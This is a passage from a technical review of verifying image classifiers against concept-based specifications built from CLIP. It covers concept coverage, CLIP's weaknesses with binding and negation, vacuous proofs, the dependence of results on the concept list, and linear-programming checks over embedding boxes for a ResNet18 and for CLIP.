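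Representations were weaker for pairs with low coverage in all three datasets, and training on concept labels did not close the gap. Part of the gap may come from the measure. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the images that show a concept and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Its ordinary F1 score is 0.84 if half of the images show the concept, but only 0.43 if 5% do. Macro-F1 reduces this effect but does not remove it.

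To learn more about cause and effect, Ahammed and colleagues chose 24 species-concept pairs from CUB and varied how much of the training evidence for each pair they kept, from 100% to 75%, 50%, 25%, a single example or none. The species still appeared with other concepts and the concept still appeared in other species, so the experiment removed only the combination. They repeated the training five times and tested the resulting models on unchanged images.

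Removing the evidence made almost no difference to the scores. For a model trained on concept labels in the ordinary way, macro-F1 fell from 0.675 with all the evidence (95% confidence interval 0.630 to 0.717) to 0.665 with none (0.619 to 0.708), and the intervals overlap almost completely. The scores of the other four methods tested rose slightly. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that reducing coverage degrades the representation.

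At zero coverage, the researchers' own method, SemCovNet, which shares information between classes and concepts, scored 0.021 higher than a method that gives more weight to rare pairs (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.037) and 0.022 higher than one that optimises for the worst-performing groups (0.010 to 0.036). But with all the evidence available, it already led these methods by 0.029 and 0.024, so its lead at zero coverage is not evidence that it handles missing data better. Its lead of 0.017 over ordinary training on concept labels could be due to chance, since the interval runs from −0.001 to 0.036.

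Low coverage is correlated with weaker representations, but the experiment does not show that it causes them. A likely explanation is that the model learned the concept from other species and could apply it to the missing combination. A lack of data may matter much more for concepts that are rare in every class, which the experiment did not test.

### The training objective

More training data helps only if the objective gives the model a reason to use it. CLIP's objective rewards the model for telling the correct caption from the other captions in the batch. For image i, the loss is

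loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

Here s(i, k) is the cosine similarity between image i and caption k, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. CLIP also applies the same loss in the other direction, from captions to images.

The loss becomes small as soon as the correct caption scores well above the others. Suppose one caption in the batch reads "a red car next to a blue van" and no other caption mentions both a car and a van. The words "car" and "van" are then enough to find the right image. The model gains almost nothing by learning which vehicle is red or where it stands. It would have to learn which one is red if the batch also contained "a blue car next to a red van", but random batches rarely contain such pairs.

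Captions leave out most of what an image shows. People who caption a photograph of a truck rarely mention its wheels, and they hardly ever list things that are absent. An image encoder can therefore match images to captions very well without representing the details that captions omit.

Alhamoud and colleagues tested how far data and objective can each improve negation. They fine-tuned CLIP on about ten million images with different captions and measured its accuracy on the four-choice questions from COCO:

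| Fine-tuning | Accuracy on negation questions | Ordinary retrieval (Recall@5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 54.8% |
| Original captions | 34.7% | 58.8% |
| Captions that also name absent objects | 47.3% | 58.5% |
| The same, plus a choice among similar captions | 54.4% | 54.2% |

Recall@5 is the share of ordinary queries for which the right image is among the first five results. The last row adds a second loss that trains the model to pick an image's true caption over three misleading ones. Captions with negation raised accuracy by 12.6 points over the original captions, so scarce data is part of the problem. Adding the second loss and its misleading captions raised accuracy by another 7.1 points but lowered Recall@5 by 4.3 points. The best model in the table still got nearly half of the questions wrong.

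*Bi-MCQ* argues that models handle negation poorly partly because of how they define and compare the relationship between image and text, and not only because data is scarce. The results of Alhamoud and colleagues are compatible with this view, but they do not show how much each factor contributes, because the misleading captions in the last row are also new data.

### The limits of a single shared vector

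Kang and colleagues argue that no retraining can fix CLIP, because the fault is in the geometry of its embedding space. According to their abstract, no CLIP-like space can correctly represent any two of basic image content, binding, spatial relations and negation at the same time. The proofs in the paper cover less than this. They are meant to show that a space that represents basic content correctly cannot also represent any of the other three.

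The argument is about an idealised CLIP. Every image and text has a vector of length 1, cosine similarity is the only score, and the encoders can place each vector wherever is best. There are no more object concepts than dimensions, and no two concepts overlap in meaning. For binding, the proof has four steps:

1. An image of a car and a ball should be as close as possible to "car" and "ball" and as far as possible from all other objects. If the vectors of all objects roughly cancel out when added together, the best position is the sum of the car vector and the ball vector, scaled to length 1.
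2. An image of a red car should still be close to other images of cars, so its vector is the car vector plus a small shift. Kang and colleagues assume that this shift points in the direction of the text vector for "red".
3. If red suits cars and balls equally well, the shift is the same size for both. The same holds for black.
4. The vector for a red car and a black ball is then the sum of car, ball, red and black, each with its own weight. A black car and a red ball give exactly the same sum.

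Suppose car, ball, red and black each have their own dimension, in that order, and an image's vector is the sum of its objects' vectors. A red car is about (0.9, 0, 0.44, 0) and a black ball is about (0, 0.9, 0, 0.44), which add up to (0.9, 0.9, 0.44, 0.44). A black car, (0.9, 0, 0, 0.44), and a red ball, (0, 0.9, 0.44, 0), have the same sum, so no scoring method can tell the two images apart from their vectors.

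The result depends heavily on the first two steps. The conditions written for these steps require only that the image be closer to "car" and "ball" than to other objects, and many vectors satisfy them. For example, an added fifth dimension could have the value 0.1 for the red car and black ball and −0.1 for the black car and red ball. Both vectors would still be close to "car" and "ball", and their similarity to each other would be 0.99 instead of 1. If each caption had the same extra value as its image, cosine similarity would pick the right caption. The proof excludes this solution by requiring the best possible position in the first step and a shift along the text vector in the second. Kang and colleagues also show that random deviations from the assumed shift leave the two images almost identical, but almost identical vectors can still differ in the extra dimension.

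The experiments of Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that the real CLIP uses such room to embed the two arrangements differently, since their linear probes could not have reached 95% if both had the same embedding. The proof is therefore best read as explaining why binding tends to be a weak signal in a shared space, not as establishing that the signal must be absent.

Kang and colleagues derive that the vector for "not dog" must be the opposite of the vector for "dog". But negating two vectors doesn't change their similarity, since (−a) · (−b) = a · b. "Not dog" and "not cat" would then be no more alike than "dog" and "cat", although both negations are true of almost every other object. For spatial relations, Kang and colleagues use three images to argue that a space cannot represent both where an object is in the picture and where it is relative to another object. These proofs also assume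 ideal positions for the vectors.

The formula in the first step may also explain why counting is hard, although Kang and colleagues do not discuss this. Adding two copies of the car vector and scaling the result to length 1 gives the car vector again, so one car and two cars would have the same vector.

One remedy is to keep the separate vectors that CLIP computes for each word and each image patch, calculate the similarity between every word and every patch, and use a small neural network to turn this grid of similarities into a score. With training on COCO photographs, accuracy rose from 30.5% to 63.7% on WhatsUp and from 20.2% to 39.9% on CLEVR-bind, but only from 41.5% to 48.6% on negation.

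In a second comparison, which used computer-generated training images, the grid method reached 62.6% on WhatsUp, while fine-tuning CLIP itself on the same images gave 25.5%. This is good evidence that reducing an image to one vector discards useful information about positions, regardless of how strong the proof is. However, the version of the method trained on COCO reduced accuracy on a benchmark of flower species from 67.7% to 43.7%.

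### Models trained without text

The network under verification often has no text encoder, like the ResNet18 in the running example. Ahammed and colleagues found the link between low coverage and weak representations with DINOv3, an image encoder trained without text, so the link applies to at least some models without a text encoder. They did not test small networks such as ResNet18.

Confusion over "not" and misplaced labels are problems of CLIP-like models, because both arise in the text encoder or when image embeddings are compared with its output. A ResNet18 inherits these problems if its concept directions come from CLIP captions through an affine map, but not if they come from probes trained on labelled images.

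It is less clear whether the ResNet18 represents binding and spatial relations poorly. The proofs of Kang and colleagues do not apply to it, because its embeddings do not all have length 1 and its head does not use cosine similarity. However, a ResNet18 produces its embedding by averaging features over all positions in the image, which may discard positions and counts in a similar way. This has to be tested on the network for each concept.

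## How missing and weak concepts limit what a specification can state

Anyone can still write a requirement using a concept that failed the test, and a verifier may even prove it, but the proof can show much less than readers assume.

### Images with the same embedding

Suppose a camera photographs a road once when it is dry and once when it is wet, and the encoder returns the same embedding w for both pictures. Every Con_spec specification then has the same truth value for both. The proof follows the grammar:

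1. A strength predicate compares cos(M·w + d, q₁) with cos(M·w + d, q₂). Both pictures supply the same w, so the result is the same.
2. The statement predict(x, c) depends only on head(w), which is also the same.
3. "Not", "and" and "or" determine the truth value of an expression from the truth values of its parts. If the parts agree for both pictures, so does the whole.

Mangal and colleagues use an induction of this kind to show that the verifier can leave out the encoder, because specifications depend only on the embedding. For the same reason, no specification can refer to anything the encoder has discarded.

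The affine map cannot restore the difference, because M·w + d is the same whenever w is the same. A more flexible map or a probe on w would have the same problem. The affine map can also lose information that the embedding still contains. If M maps a direction to zero, two embeddings that differ only in that direction become identical in CLIP's space.

Some requirements can be refuted this way without a verifier. If the network must output "slow down" for the wet road and "keep speed" for the dry one, it will be wrong on at least one picture because it gives both the same output. If the requirement covers only the wet road, the network can still meet it by outputting "slow down" for both.

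Exact coincidences are probably rare, but near ones are easy to find. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched ImageNet and another image collection for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. Two vectors of length 1 with a similarity of 0.95 are about 0.32 apart, so the strength of a concept can differ by up to 0.32 between the images, more than enough to reverse a comparison between strengths of 0.27 and 0.18. A near coincidence therefore does not prove that CLIP has lost the difference between the images.

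CLIP does badly on such pairs. *un²CLIP* (2025) describes a benchmark with 15 pairs for each of nine visual patterns, in which a pair counts as correct only if the model matches both images to the right captions. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports that CLIP ViT-B/16 gets 12.59% right, or 17 of 135 pairs. Choosing a caption at random for each image would give 25%. CLIP probably does worse because it often gives both images the same caption, which always counts as an error. The pairs were chosen to be hard for CLIP, so the figure does not apply to ordinary images.

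### What a single plane can separate

A difference that survives in the embedding may still be impossible to express with a strength predicate. Let u be the difference between the two concept vectors, each scaled to length 1:

u = q₁/‖q₁‖ − q₂/‖q₂‖

Both cosines divide by the length of z = M·w + d, so this length cancels out. The predicate con₁ > con₂ is then true exactly when

u · z > 0, or (Mᵀu) · w + u · d > 0.

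This inequality is linear in w, so its boundary is the equivalent of a plane in 512-dimensional space, and the predicate is true on one side of it.

A single plane cannot represent a concept that switches between true and false more than once along a straight line, because a line that crosses a plane does so only once. "Medium-sized" is a likely example if size varies along a line, since it is false at both ends and true in between. Another example is "exactly one of the red and green lamps is lit". If each lamp has its own dimension, with 0 for dark and 1 for lit, the concept is true at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but false at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and no straight line separates the two pairs of points.

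Boolean combinations recover the lamp concept. Let R stand for "red lamp lit > red lamp dark" and G for the same comparison with green. The requirement is then

(R ∧ ¬G) ∨ (¬R ∧ G).

A user can combine half-spaces with "and" to keep only their overlap, and can use "or" to join separate regions, such as those for ambulances and fire engines. With enough planes, these combinations can approximate complicated shapes.

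Strength predicates contain no constant, so all their planes pass through the origin of CLIP's space. A user therefore cannot place two parallel planes around a middle range of strengths.

Con_spec depends only on the order of the concept strengths. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) evaluates all 18 × 18 = 324 predicates for its running example. Eighteen of them compare a concept with itself and are always false. The rest compare 153 pairs of concepts in both directions, and the ranking of the 18 strengths determines all their results. Two images with the same label and the same ranking therefore satisfy the same specifications. For example, if ears have a strength of 0.18 and no other concept has a strength between 0.18 and 0.27, it makes no difference whether wheels have a strength of 0.27 or 0.19.

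Adding a concept to the list gives 18 more planes. A probe with a threshold allows planes that do not pass through the origin. A non-linear concept map allows curved boundaries but makes the proof harder.

### Correct proofs with the wrong meaning

When a concept direction does not match what people mean by the word, the effect depends on where the concept appears in the requirement. For example, a person would say an image violates "if A, then B" when A is true and B is false. The verifier rules out only images where A is true and B is false according to the concept map. The proof can therefore miss a real violation if the map fails to detect A or wrongly detects B.

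If the map misses a faded stop sign, for example, the requirement does not prevent the network from accelerating. Detecting a stop sign in a red advertisement is the opposite error, which makes the requirement stricter than intended and produces false alarms.

Counterexamples can mislead for similar reasons. Dankworth and colleagues describe two ways in which an altered image can violate "red and octagonal implies stop sign". The network may no longer output "stop sign", or a probe may still classify the sign as red after the alteration has turned it grey. Someone has to look at the image to tell which error occurred.

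Mangal and colleagues suggest moving logic into the captions, for example by treating "wheels and metallic" as one concept. This would shorten specifications but lose the advantage of logical operators that do not depend on CLIP. Kang and colleagues mention that CLIP-based search engines return pictures of yellow coats for "not a yellow coat".

### How errors add up across predicates

Suppose a property combines three strength predicates, and each agrees with human judgement on 95% of images. Each then disagrees on 5%, so at least one disagrees on at most

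5% + 5% + 5% = 15%.

On the remaining images, all three predicates have the truth value that a person would give them, and so does any Boolean combination of them. If the verifier has proved the property for the concept map, a person would also judge it to hold on these images. On the other 15%, it can fail despite the proof. The worst case occurs, for example, if the property requires all three predicates to be true, each error is a false predicate marked as true, and no two errors fall on the same image.

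The same reasoning gives a limit of k · e for k predicates that each disagree on a share e of images. The table uses e = 5%.

| Predicates | Upper limit on failures | Share with any disagreement if errors are independent | Agreement needed from each for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 15% | 14.3% | 98.3% |
| 12 | 60% | 46.0% | 99.6% |

The last row applies to hasCon(wheels) for trucks, which compares wheels with 12 irrelevant concepts. The errors in these comparisons probably overlap, because a low strength for wheels affects all 12. The real share is therefore likely to be well below 60%, but the overlap needs to be measured to confirm this.

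The choice of images matters even more. If only 1% of images contain a stop sign, a predicate that never detects one still agrees with people on 99% of images. The limit for a stop-sign requirement is therefore informative only if agreement is measured on images that show stop signs.

### Conditions that no input meets

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the standard query, in which the requirement is an implication. If no input in the region meets the implication's condition, the requirement is true whatever the network does. Logicians call this vacuous truth, and it probably explains the traffic-sign proofs of Xie and colleagues.

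Hardware engineers have long had the problem of specifications that pass vacuously. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which is true of any system that never receives a request. The paper cites IBM researchers who observed in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. According to those researchers, a vacuous pass always revealed a real fault in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

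A weak concept can cause the same problem in a perception model. If "stop sign" is compared with "traffic light" and is weaker everywhere in the region, hasCon(stop sign) is never true. The verifier will then prove that stop signs imply "decelerate", even for a network that always accelerates.

To check for this, one can replace part of the formula and run the verifier again. *LASA* (2025) states the underlying theorem: a part of a formula has no effect if replacing it with "true" and with "false" gives the same result. For an implication, this leads to two additional runs:

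- Replace the conclusion with "false". The verifier now has to prove that the condition never holds. If it succeeds, the original proof was vacuous. If it finds a counterexample, that input meets the condition.
- Replace the condition with "true". If the conclusion still holds throughout the region, the condition was irrelevant.

For example, let the region contain all embeddings (w₁, w₂) with entries between 0 and 1, and let the condition be w₁ + w₂ > 3. The sum never exceeds 2, so the run with "false" as its conclusion succeeds, which shows that the proof is vacuous. For "truck implies wheels > ears", if the run without the condition succeeded, wheels would be stronger than ears for every label in the region. The property would be true but would not show any connection between wheels and the label "truck".

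An embedding that meets the condition may not correspond to any real photograph, so it also helps to count the test images that meet it. A requirement whose condition holds on three of 500 photographs of stop signs is not vacuous, but it offers very little protection. In the running example, Mangal and colleagues found no violations in three of 21 small regions, because each contained only one embedding. The condition was met in those three regions, but an ordinary test would have established as much.

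### Dependence on the concept list

Adding a concept to the comparison list can change whether hasCon is true, even when the image and the model stay the same. Suppose an image has a strength of 0.27 for wheels, 0.18 for ears and 0.15 for wings. Then hasCon(wheels) is true. Adding "tyres" to the list, with a strength of 0.29, makes hasCon(wheels) false.

Each new concept adds a comparison, so it can make hasCon false but never make it true. If hasCon is the condition of a requirement, a longer list makes the requirement apply to fewer images, so old proofs remain valid but cover less. If hasCon is the conclusion, a longer list makes the requirement harder to meet, and old proofs may no longer hold. A developer could weaken the stop-sign requirement without changing its formula by adding "red sign" and "road sign" to the list. The list is part of the specification, so any change to it should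 be reviewed like a change to the formula. Single strength predicates do not depend on the list.

A specification published by Mangal and colleagues shows how easily this goes wrong:

hasCon(metallic) ∧ hasCon(wheels) ∧ ¬hasCon(ears) ⇒ predict(truck) ∨ predict(car)

The specification's concept list contains three concepts, "metallic", "wheels" and "ears". If hasCon compares each concept with all the others, the condition requires metallic to be stronger than wheels and wheels to be stronger than metallic. This is impossible, so even a classifier that labels everything "bird" satisfies the specification. Comparisons are usually restricted to irrelevant concepts, which here leaves only "ears". This fixes hasCon(metallic) and hasCon(wheels) but leaves hasCon(ears) with no comparisons. An "and" over an empty list counts as true, so hasCon(ears) is always true and the condition, which requires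 ¬hasCon(ears), is still impossible. The specification works only if each concept has its own comparison list, for example with ears compared to wheels and metallic.

Limiting the comparison to irrelevant concepts also assumes that someone knows what the image shows. Hu and colleagues list "wet" as relevant to ships and frogs but not to trucks. In a photograph of a truck in heavy rain, "wet" might be stronger than "wheels", and hasCon(wheels) would then be false although the wheels are visible.

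### The rule to verify only well-represented concepts

Mangal and colleagues do not try to verify concepts that the vision-language model represents poorly, which keeps their remaining proofs meaningful. A proof about a poorly represented pedestrian concept could lead people to think a hazard is covered when it is not, which may be worse than having no proof.

But the rule selects requirements by what CLIP has learned, not by the harm a failure would cause. Requirements about unusual hazards, such as a load fallen onto the road, may matter most, but they are also likely to involve concepts that are rare in the training data. Mangal and colleagues expect larger vision-language models to provide better concept maps. Larger models may help with some concepts, but larger versions of CLIP were no better at negation.

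Losing a small share of the requirements can also leave a class with none. The only relevant concept for frogs is "wet". If it failed the test, 62 of the 522 predicates in the running example (12%) would have to be removed, including all 17 for frogs.

The rule also checks for the concept in the wrong model. CLIP may represent a wet road well while the ResNet18 has lost it. That loss would be serious, because the ResNet18's head cannot respond to a difference that its embedding does not contain. It is reasonable to leave the concept out of the proof, but not to drop the requirement from the assessment. Testers can still check the network's output on photographs that people have labelled "wet road", which requires no concept map but gives only a statistical result for those photographs.

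### Remedies and their costs

The remedy depends on where the concept was lost. Koishigarina and colleagues point out that an encoder lacking the information has to be retrained, while a poor match between image and text may need only a small adjustment. Adjusting the text vectors also leaves stored image embeddings usable.

To locate faults in the classifier, Hu and colleagues take images that the ResNet18 misclassifies and CLIP classifies correctly, and give the translated ResNet18 embedding of each to CLIP's zero-shot classifier. They attribute the error to the encoder if the answer is still wrong, and to the head if it is right. They attribute about 40% of ordinary misclassifications to the encoder, and 90% of those on images altered to fool the network. An error in the affine map would look like an encoder error, so these shares may be too high. A head error takes much less computation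 to fix, because the head has only 5,130 parameters to retrain.

New labels help when the text direction misses a concept that the embedding contains, but no number of labels can recover a concept that the encoder has discarded. Labeling requires collecting and checking photographs, including separate ones for the test. Generated images take less work but may differ from real ones, which is why Dankworth and colleagues mixed some original photographs into their training data.

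An earlier layer may still contain such a concept. Each layer computes its output from the one before, so later layers can lose distinctions between images but cannot add new ones. The last step of the ResNet18's encoder averages each of 512 features over all positions, 49 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Averaging is linear, so moving the cut to just before this step keeps the head linear and preserves information about position. The verifier then has to handle 25,088 numbers instead of 512. Fitting the affine map also becomes harder, since each of its outputs would have more weights than there are training images in RIVAL10. Any earlier cut adds non-linear operations to the proof.

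Retraining the encoder takes the most work of the remedies, and it may not succeed. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment* trained CLIP to match DINOv2's similarities between images. For ViT-B/16, this raised the number of correct pairs, out of the 135 described above, from 17 to 21. In "presence of specific features", the pattern closest to a concept such as wheels, the model got none of the 15 pairs right before or after retraining. A retrained encoder also needs a new head and new concept directions.

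If a concept fails, a specification can avoid it by using a weaker or stricter requirement. A weaker one might require only that the "wheels" concept be stronger than "ears" for trucks, not stronger than all 12 irrelevant concepts. The network may then label an image "truck" even if "wings" is stronger than "wheels". If the "stop sign" concept fails but "traffic sign" works, a stricter specification can require the car to slow down at every traffic sign. This covers stop signs as long as the network recognizes them as traffic signs, but it causes a lot of unnecessary braking.

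Narrowing the domain in which a model operates can remove the need for a missing or weak concept. For example, a vehicle that drives only on dry roads needs no requirement about wet ones. However, its owner cannot use it in the rain, and the vehicle needs another way to detect rain because its camera network cannot be relied on for that.

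## Choosing the region and running the verifier

A verifier can check "truck implies wheels > ears" only over a specified set of inputs, and whether the proof succeeds depends largely on which set is chosen. Mangal and colleagues define the set by limits on the embedding instead of the pixels. This keeps the computation small but makes it harder to tell which photographs a proof covers.

### Leaving the encoder out of the proof

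Let B be a set of images and encoder(B) the set of their embeddings. For any specification e, the central theorem of Mangal and colleagues is:

the whole network satisfies e on B ⇔ the head satisfies e on encoder(B)

On the right-hand side, the concept map takes the embedding w directly instead of computing it from an image. Since specifications depend on an image only through w, e has the same truth value for an image and for its embedding. The set encoder(B) contains exactly the embeddings of the images in B, so e is true of every image in B exactly when it is true of every embedding in encoder(B).

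The theorem is exact and holds for any encoder, regardless of depth. In the running example, it lets the verifier analyze a single linear layer instead of the whole convolutional network.

However, nobody can write down encoder(B) for a useful B, such as all photographs of trucks, so the user has to choose a simpler region of embedding space. If the verifier proves e over that region, e holds for every image whose embedding lies inside it. A counterexample is less conclusive, because there may be no image with that embedding.

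### Why a proof for all inputs fails

Mangal and colleagues considered requiring the property to hold for every possible input and found this too strong. Most lists of pixel values look like noise, and a developer learns nothing useful from a violation on noise.

With a linear head, the 503 or more dimensions that do not affect the label also rule out a proof over the whole embedding space. Some movements in these dimensions almost certainly change the strength of wheels relative to ears, and moving far enough in the right direction makes ears stronger than wheels while the label stays "truck". The only exception would be if the direction that separates wheels from ears were an exact combination of the nine score differences that determine the label, which is very unlikely in 512 dimensions.

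The ideal region would contain the embeddings of all realistic photographs and nothing else. According to Mangal and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to describe such a set mathematically, so they approximate it with boxes.

### Three boxes around real images

Each box starts from a group of RIVAL10 images. For each of the 512 embedding entries, the lowest value in the group becomes the lower limit and the highest value becomes the upper limit. Mangal and colleagues try three kinds of group:

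- A₁ contains all images that the ResNet18 labels as the class, including those it labels wrongly.
- A₂ contains only the images that it labels correctly.
- A₃ divides the images of a class into subsets that share an activation pattern and draws a separate box around each subset.

The third approach allows that the network may recognise different trucks in different ways. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the current version of the tool this approach uses. The tool records which neurons in a layer are active for each image and trains a decision tree to predict the network's label from these records. Each path through the tree that leads to a single label becomes a pattern, such as "neuron 2 on and neuron 0 off".

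A box ignores how the embedding entries vary together. It includes points that combine the lowest value of one entry with the highest value of another, even if no photograph has both. A single unusual image can also widen the box considerably. The misclassified images in A₁ are likely to do so, since a ship labelled "truck" probably has some entries outside the normal range for trucks.

### The constraints one by one

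To check "truck implies wheels > ears" over a box, the solver looks for a counterexample, which is an embedding that meets four conditions at once:

1. The embedding lies in the box: lᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ uᵢ for each of the 512 entries.
2. The head predicts "truck": (A_truck − A_k)·w + (b_truck − b_k) ≥ 0 for each of the nine other classes k.
3. The affine map gives the corresponding vector in CLIP's space: z = M·w + d.
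4. The predicate is false: cos(z, q_ears) ≥ cos(z, q_wheels).

The first three conditions are linear, meaning they contain only sums of variables multiplied by constants. The fourth becomes linear too, because both cosines have the length of z in the denominator, so it cancels. The problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly even with thousands of variables.

The cancellation works only for comparisons. If a user required the strength of wheels to exceed 0.25, the condition would be

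(z · q_wheels) / ‖q_wheels‖ > 0.25 · ‖z‖,

and ‖z‖ would remain on the right. The vectors that satisfy this condition form a cone around the wheels direction. If the threshold is in the condition of a requirement, the solver searches inside the cone, which efficient methods can still handle. If it is in the conclusion, as in "truck implies wheels > 0.25", the solver has to search outside the cone. That set is not convex, so a straight line between two of its points can leave it, and the search becomes much harder.

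Mangal and colleagues also measure how badly a property fails. They add a variable ε to the fourth condition and ask for its largest possible value:

maximise ε such that z · (q_ears/‖q_ears‖ − q_wheels/‖q_wheels‖) ≥ ε

Because ‖z‖ has been cancelled, ε grows with the length of z and is not a difference between two cosines. A long embedding therefore gives a larger violation than a short one pointing in the same direction.

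### An example with two numbers

Suppose an embedding has only two entries and the network predicts "truck" when w₁ ≥ w₂. Let the wheels vector be (0.8, 0.6) and the ears vector (0, 1), both of length 1, and let the affine map leave every embedding unchanged. The comparison between wheels and ears then depends on

(0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂) − w₂ = 0.8w₁ − 0.4w₂,

which must be positive for every embedding in the box that the network labels "truck".

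| Embedding | Wheels score | Ears score | Wheels minus ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −1.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2 | 0.8 |

We first let both entries range from −1 to 2. The property fails, and the worst counterexample is (−1, −1), where ears exceed wheels by 0.4.

Now let w₁ range from 0.2 to 2 and w₂ from 0 to 2. The property holds, and the proof is short. The network predicts "truck" only if w₂ is at most w₁, so

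0.8w₁ − 0.4w₂ ≥ 0.8w₁ − 0.4w₁ = 0.4w₁ ≥ 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.08.

The margin of 0.08 occurs at (0.2, 0.2). For larger problems, a linear-programming solver finds a similar chain of inequalities, and anyone can check the chain without trusting the solver.

The failure in the first box would not matter for a network like the ResNet18. Its encoder ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an average over positions. Its outputs therefore can't be negative, so it never produces (−1, −1), and boxes drawn around real embeddings exclude such points. If w₁ could be as low as 0, the second box would contain (0, 0), where neither concept is stronger and the strict comparison fails.

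The example also shows that the sizes of violations and margins depend on the length of the embedding. The violation of 0.4 is five times the margin of 0.08, but the embedding (−1, −1) is also five times as long as (0.2, 0.2). Dividing each by its embedding's length gives a difference of 0.28 between the cosines in both cases.

### Results for the ResNet18

Mangal and colleagues ran the real version of this query with SCIP, a general-purpose optimisation program, on an ordinary server processor. Each property took at most a few seconds to check. With a linear head, the method is also complete, so, apart from rounding errors, a failed proof means the box contains a counterexample.

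For trucks, "rectangular > patterned" had the smallest violation over A₁, while "wheels > coloured eyes" had a large one. Every property had a smaller violation over A₂ than over A₁. The third approach produced 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars, with smaller violations overall. Different boxes satisfied different properties.

Mangal and colleagues attribute the improvement from A₁ to A₂ to the network being more likely to satisfy a requirement on images that it labels correctly. They may be right, but these results cannot show it, because the A₂ box lies inside the A₁ box, and the largest violation in a box can never exceed the largest in a box that contains it. Removing correctly labelled images would also have shrunk the box. A fairer test would compare A₂ with boxes around equally large groups of images chosen at random.

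ε describes only the worst point in the box, not how often violations occur, yet they also interpret a small ε as a sign that a property is likely to hold. Every property in this experiment holds on more than 95% of the class's training images, even the properties with large violations.

Only the three boxes that contain a single embedding, two for trucks and one for cars, had no violations. Because the properties hold only in small regions, Mangal and colleagues compare their results to local robustness proofs. They attribute many violations to unrealistic points in the boxes. Region coverage, or how many new photographs fall inside the boxes, is a separate question.

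Results from *Prophecy* require similar caution. Gopinath and colleagues explain that if the tool can't prove a pattern's rule over the whole box, it tries again with the layer's values fixed to those of one image, and then with the input fixed as well. The last attempt always succeeds because it covers only that image. A report of a successful proof should therefore give the size of the region it covers.

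### Results for CLIP

Mangal and colleagues also verified CLIP itself, used as a zero-shot classifier. This needs no affine map, and the length of the image embedding cancels in both the class comparisons and the concept comparison. They centred each box on the average embedding of a class's training images and extended it by γ standard deviations in both directions, with γ set to 0.25, 1 or 2.

The solver found counterexamples to all 37 truck properties and all 32 car properties, in every box. The violations grew from around 0.3 at γ = 0.25 to about 6 at γ = 2. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so the larger violations partly reflect the length of CLIP's embeddings.

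Apart from the effect of the class condition, the largest violation rises linearly as the box widens. A line through the two values, 0.3 at γ = 0.25 and 6 at γ = 2, reaches zero at a γ of about 0.16. A typical property would therefore become provable only when every entry stays within roughly a sixth of a standard deviation of its average. This estimate is rough because the violations differ between properties.

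To check that the boxes contained realistic embeddings, the researchers gave the average embedding of cars to an image generator, which produced recognisable if imperfect cars. This supports the choice of centre but is weak evidence about the corners, where the largest violations tend to occur. At such a corner, hundreds of entries have moved by the full allowed amount in the directions that favour the wrong concept. A corner of the smallest box is still only 0.25 · √512, or about 5.7, standard deviations from the centre, while a typical training image is √512, or about 22.6, away. The counterexamples are therefore not unusually far from the centre, but they lie in directions in which the embeddings of photographs may never vary.

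Mangal and colleagues suggest checking a softer predicate, which would allow the score for ears to exceed the score for wheels by a small amount. Developers would need to justify this tolerance based on the application, since they could otherwise raise it until the proof succeeded.

### Heads with non-linear layers

Many classifiers have several layers in the head, with a ReLU after each layer except the last. A single linear program is then no longer enough. Bollig gives a small network that computes the larger of two numbers:

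max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

Each of the three neurons can be active or inactive, which gives eight combinations. Only four matter here, because the second and third neurons cannot both be active. The network is linear within each combination, so a solver can prove or disprove a property by solving at most four linear programs. Forty neurons whose states are not known in advance can have up to 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion.

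Bollig states these problems in linear real arithmetic, the logic of linear inequalities over real numbers, and proves that a procedure can decide every statement in it. That procedure can take too long, so practical verifiers calculate bounds that rule out many combinations at once and split only the cases that remain.

Gopinath and colleagues give two timings for a small digit classifier with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. It spent 20 minutes on a rule for the digit 2, ruling out six of the nine wrong labels and timing out on the other three. The first rule concerns the last layer, whose ten numbers almost determine the label, and the second concerns the 32-neuron layer before it. Most of the difference in time probably comes from the choice of layer and the particular patterns, so the timings do not show how long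 a proof takes in general.

### Whole networks and vision transformers

A guarantee about pixels requires including the encoder in the analysis. One way is to take a small neighbourhood of a photograph, use a verifier to compute a box containing all the resulting embeddings, and solve the linear program over that box. If the property holds over the box, it holds for every image in the neighbourhood. But the box may be much wider than the true set of embeddings, so the proof may fail even if the property holds for all those images.

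Gopinath and colleagues describe a related way to split the proof in two. The verifier first proves that every input in the region follows an activation pattern at a middle layer, then that this pattern implies the required output. Each proof involves only part of the network, and the second can be reused for other input regions.

The annual verification competition is the main public comparison of tools for complete networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The teams had to fix their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets, which made it harder to tune a tool to those tests. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues again ran all the tools themselves on rented cloud computers and compared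 their speed and the size of problem they could handle. A good result in the competition does not guarantee that a tool can handle a new network with a new region.

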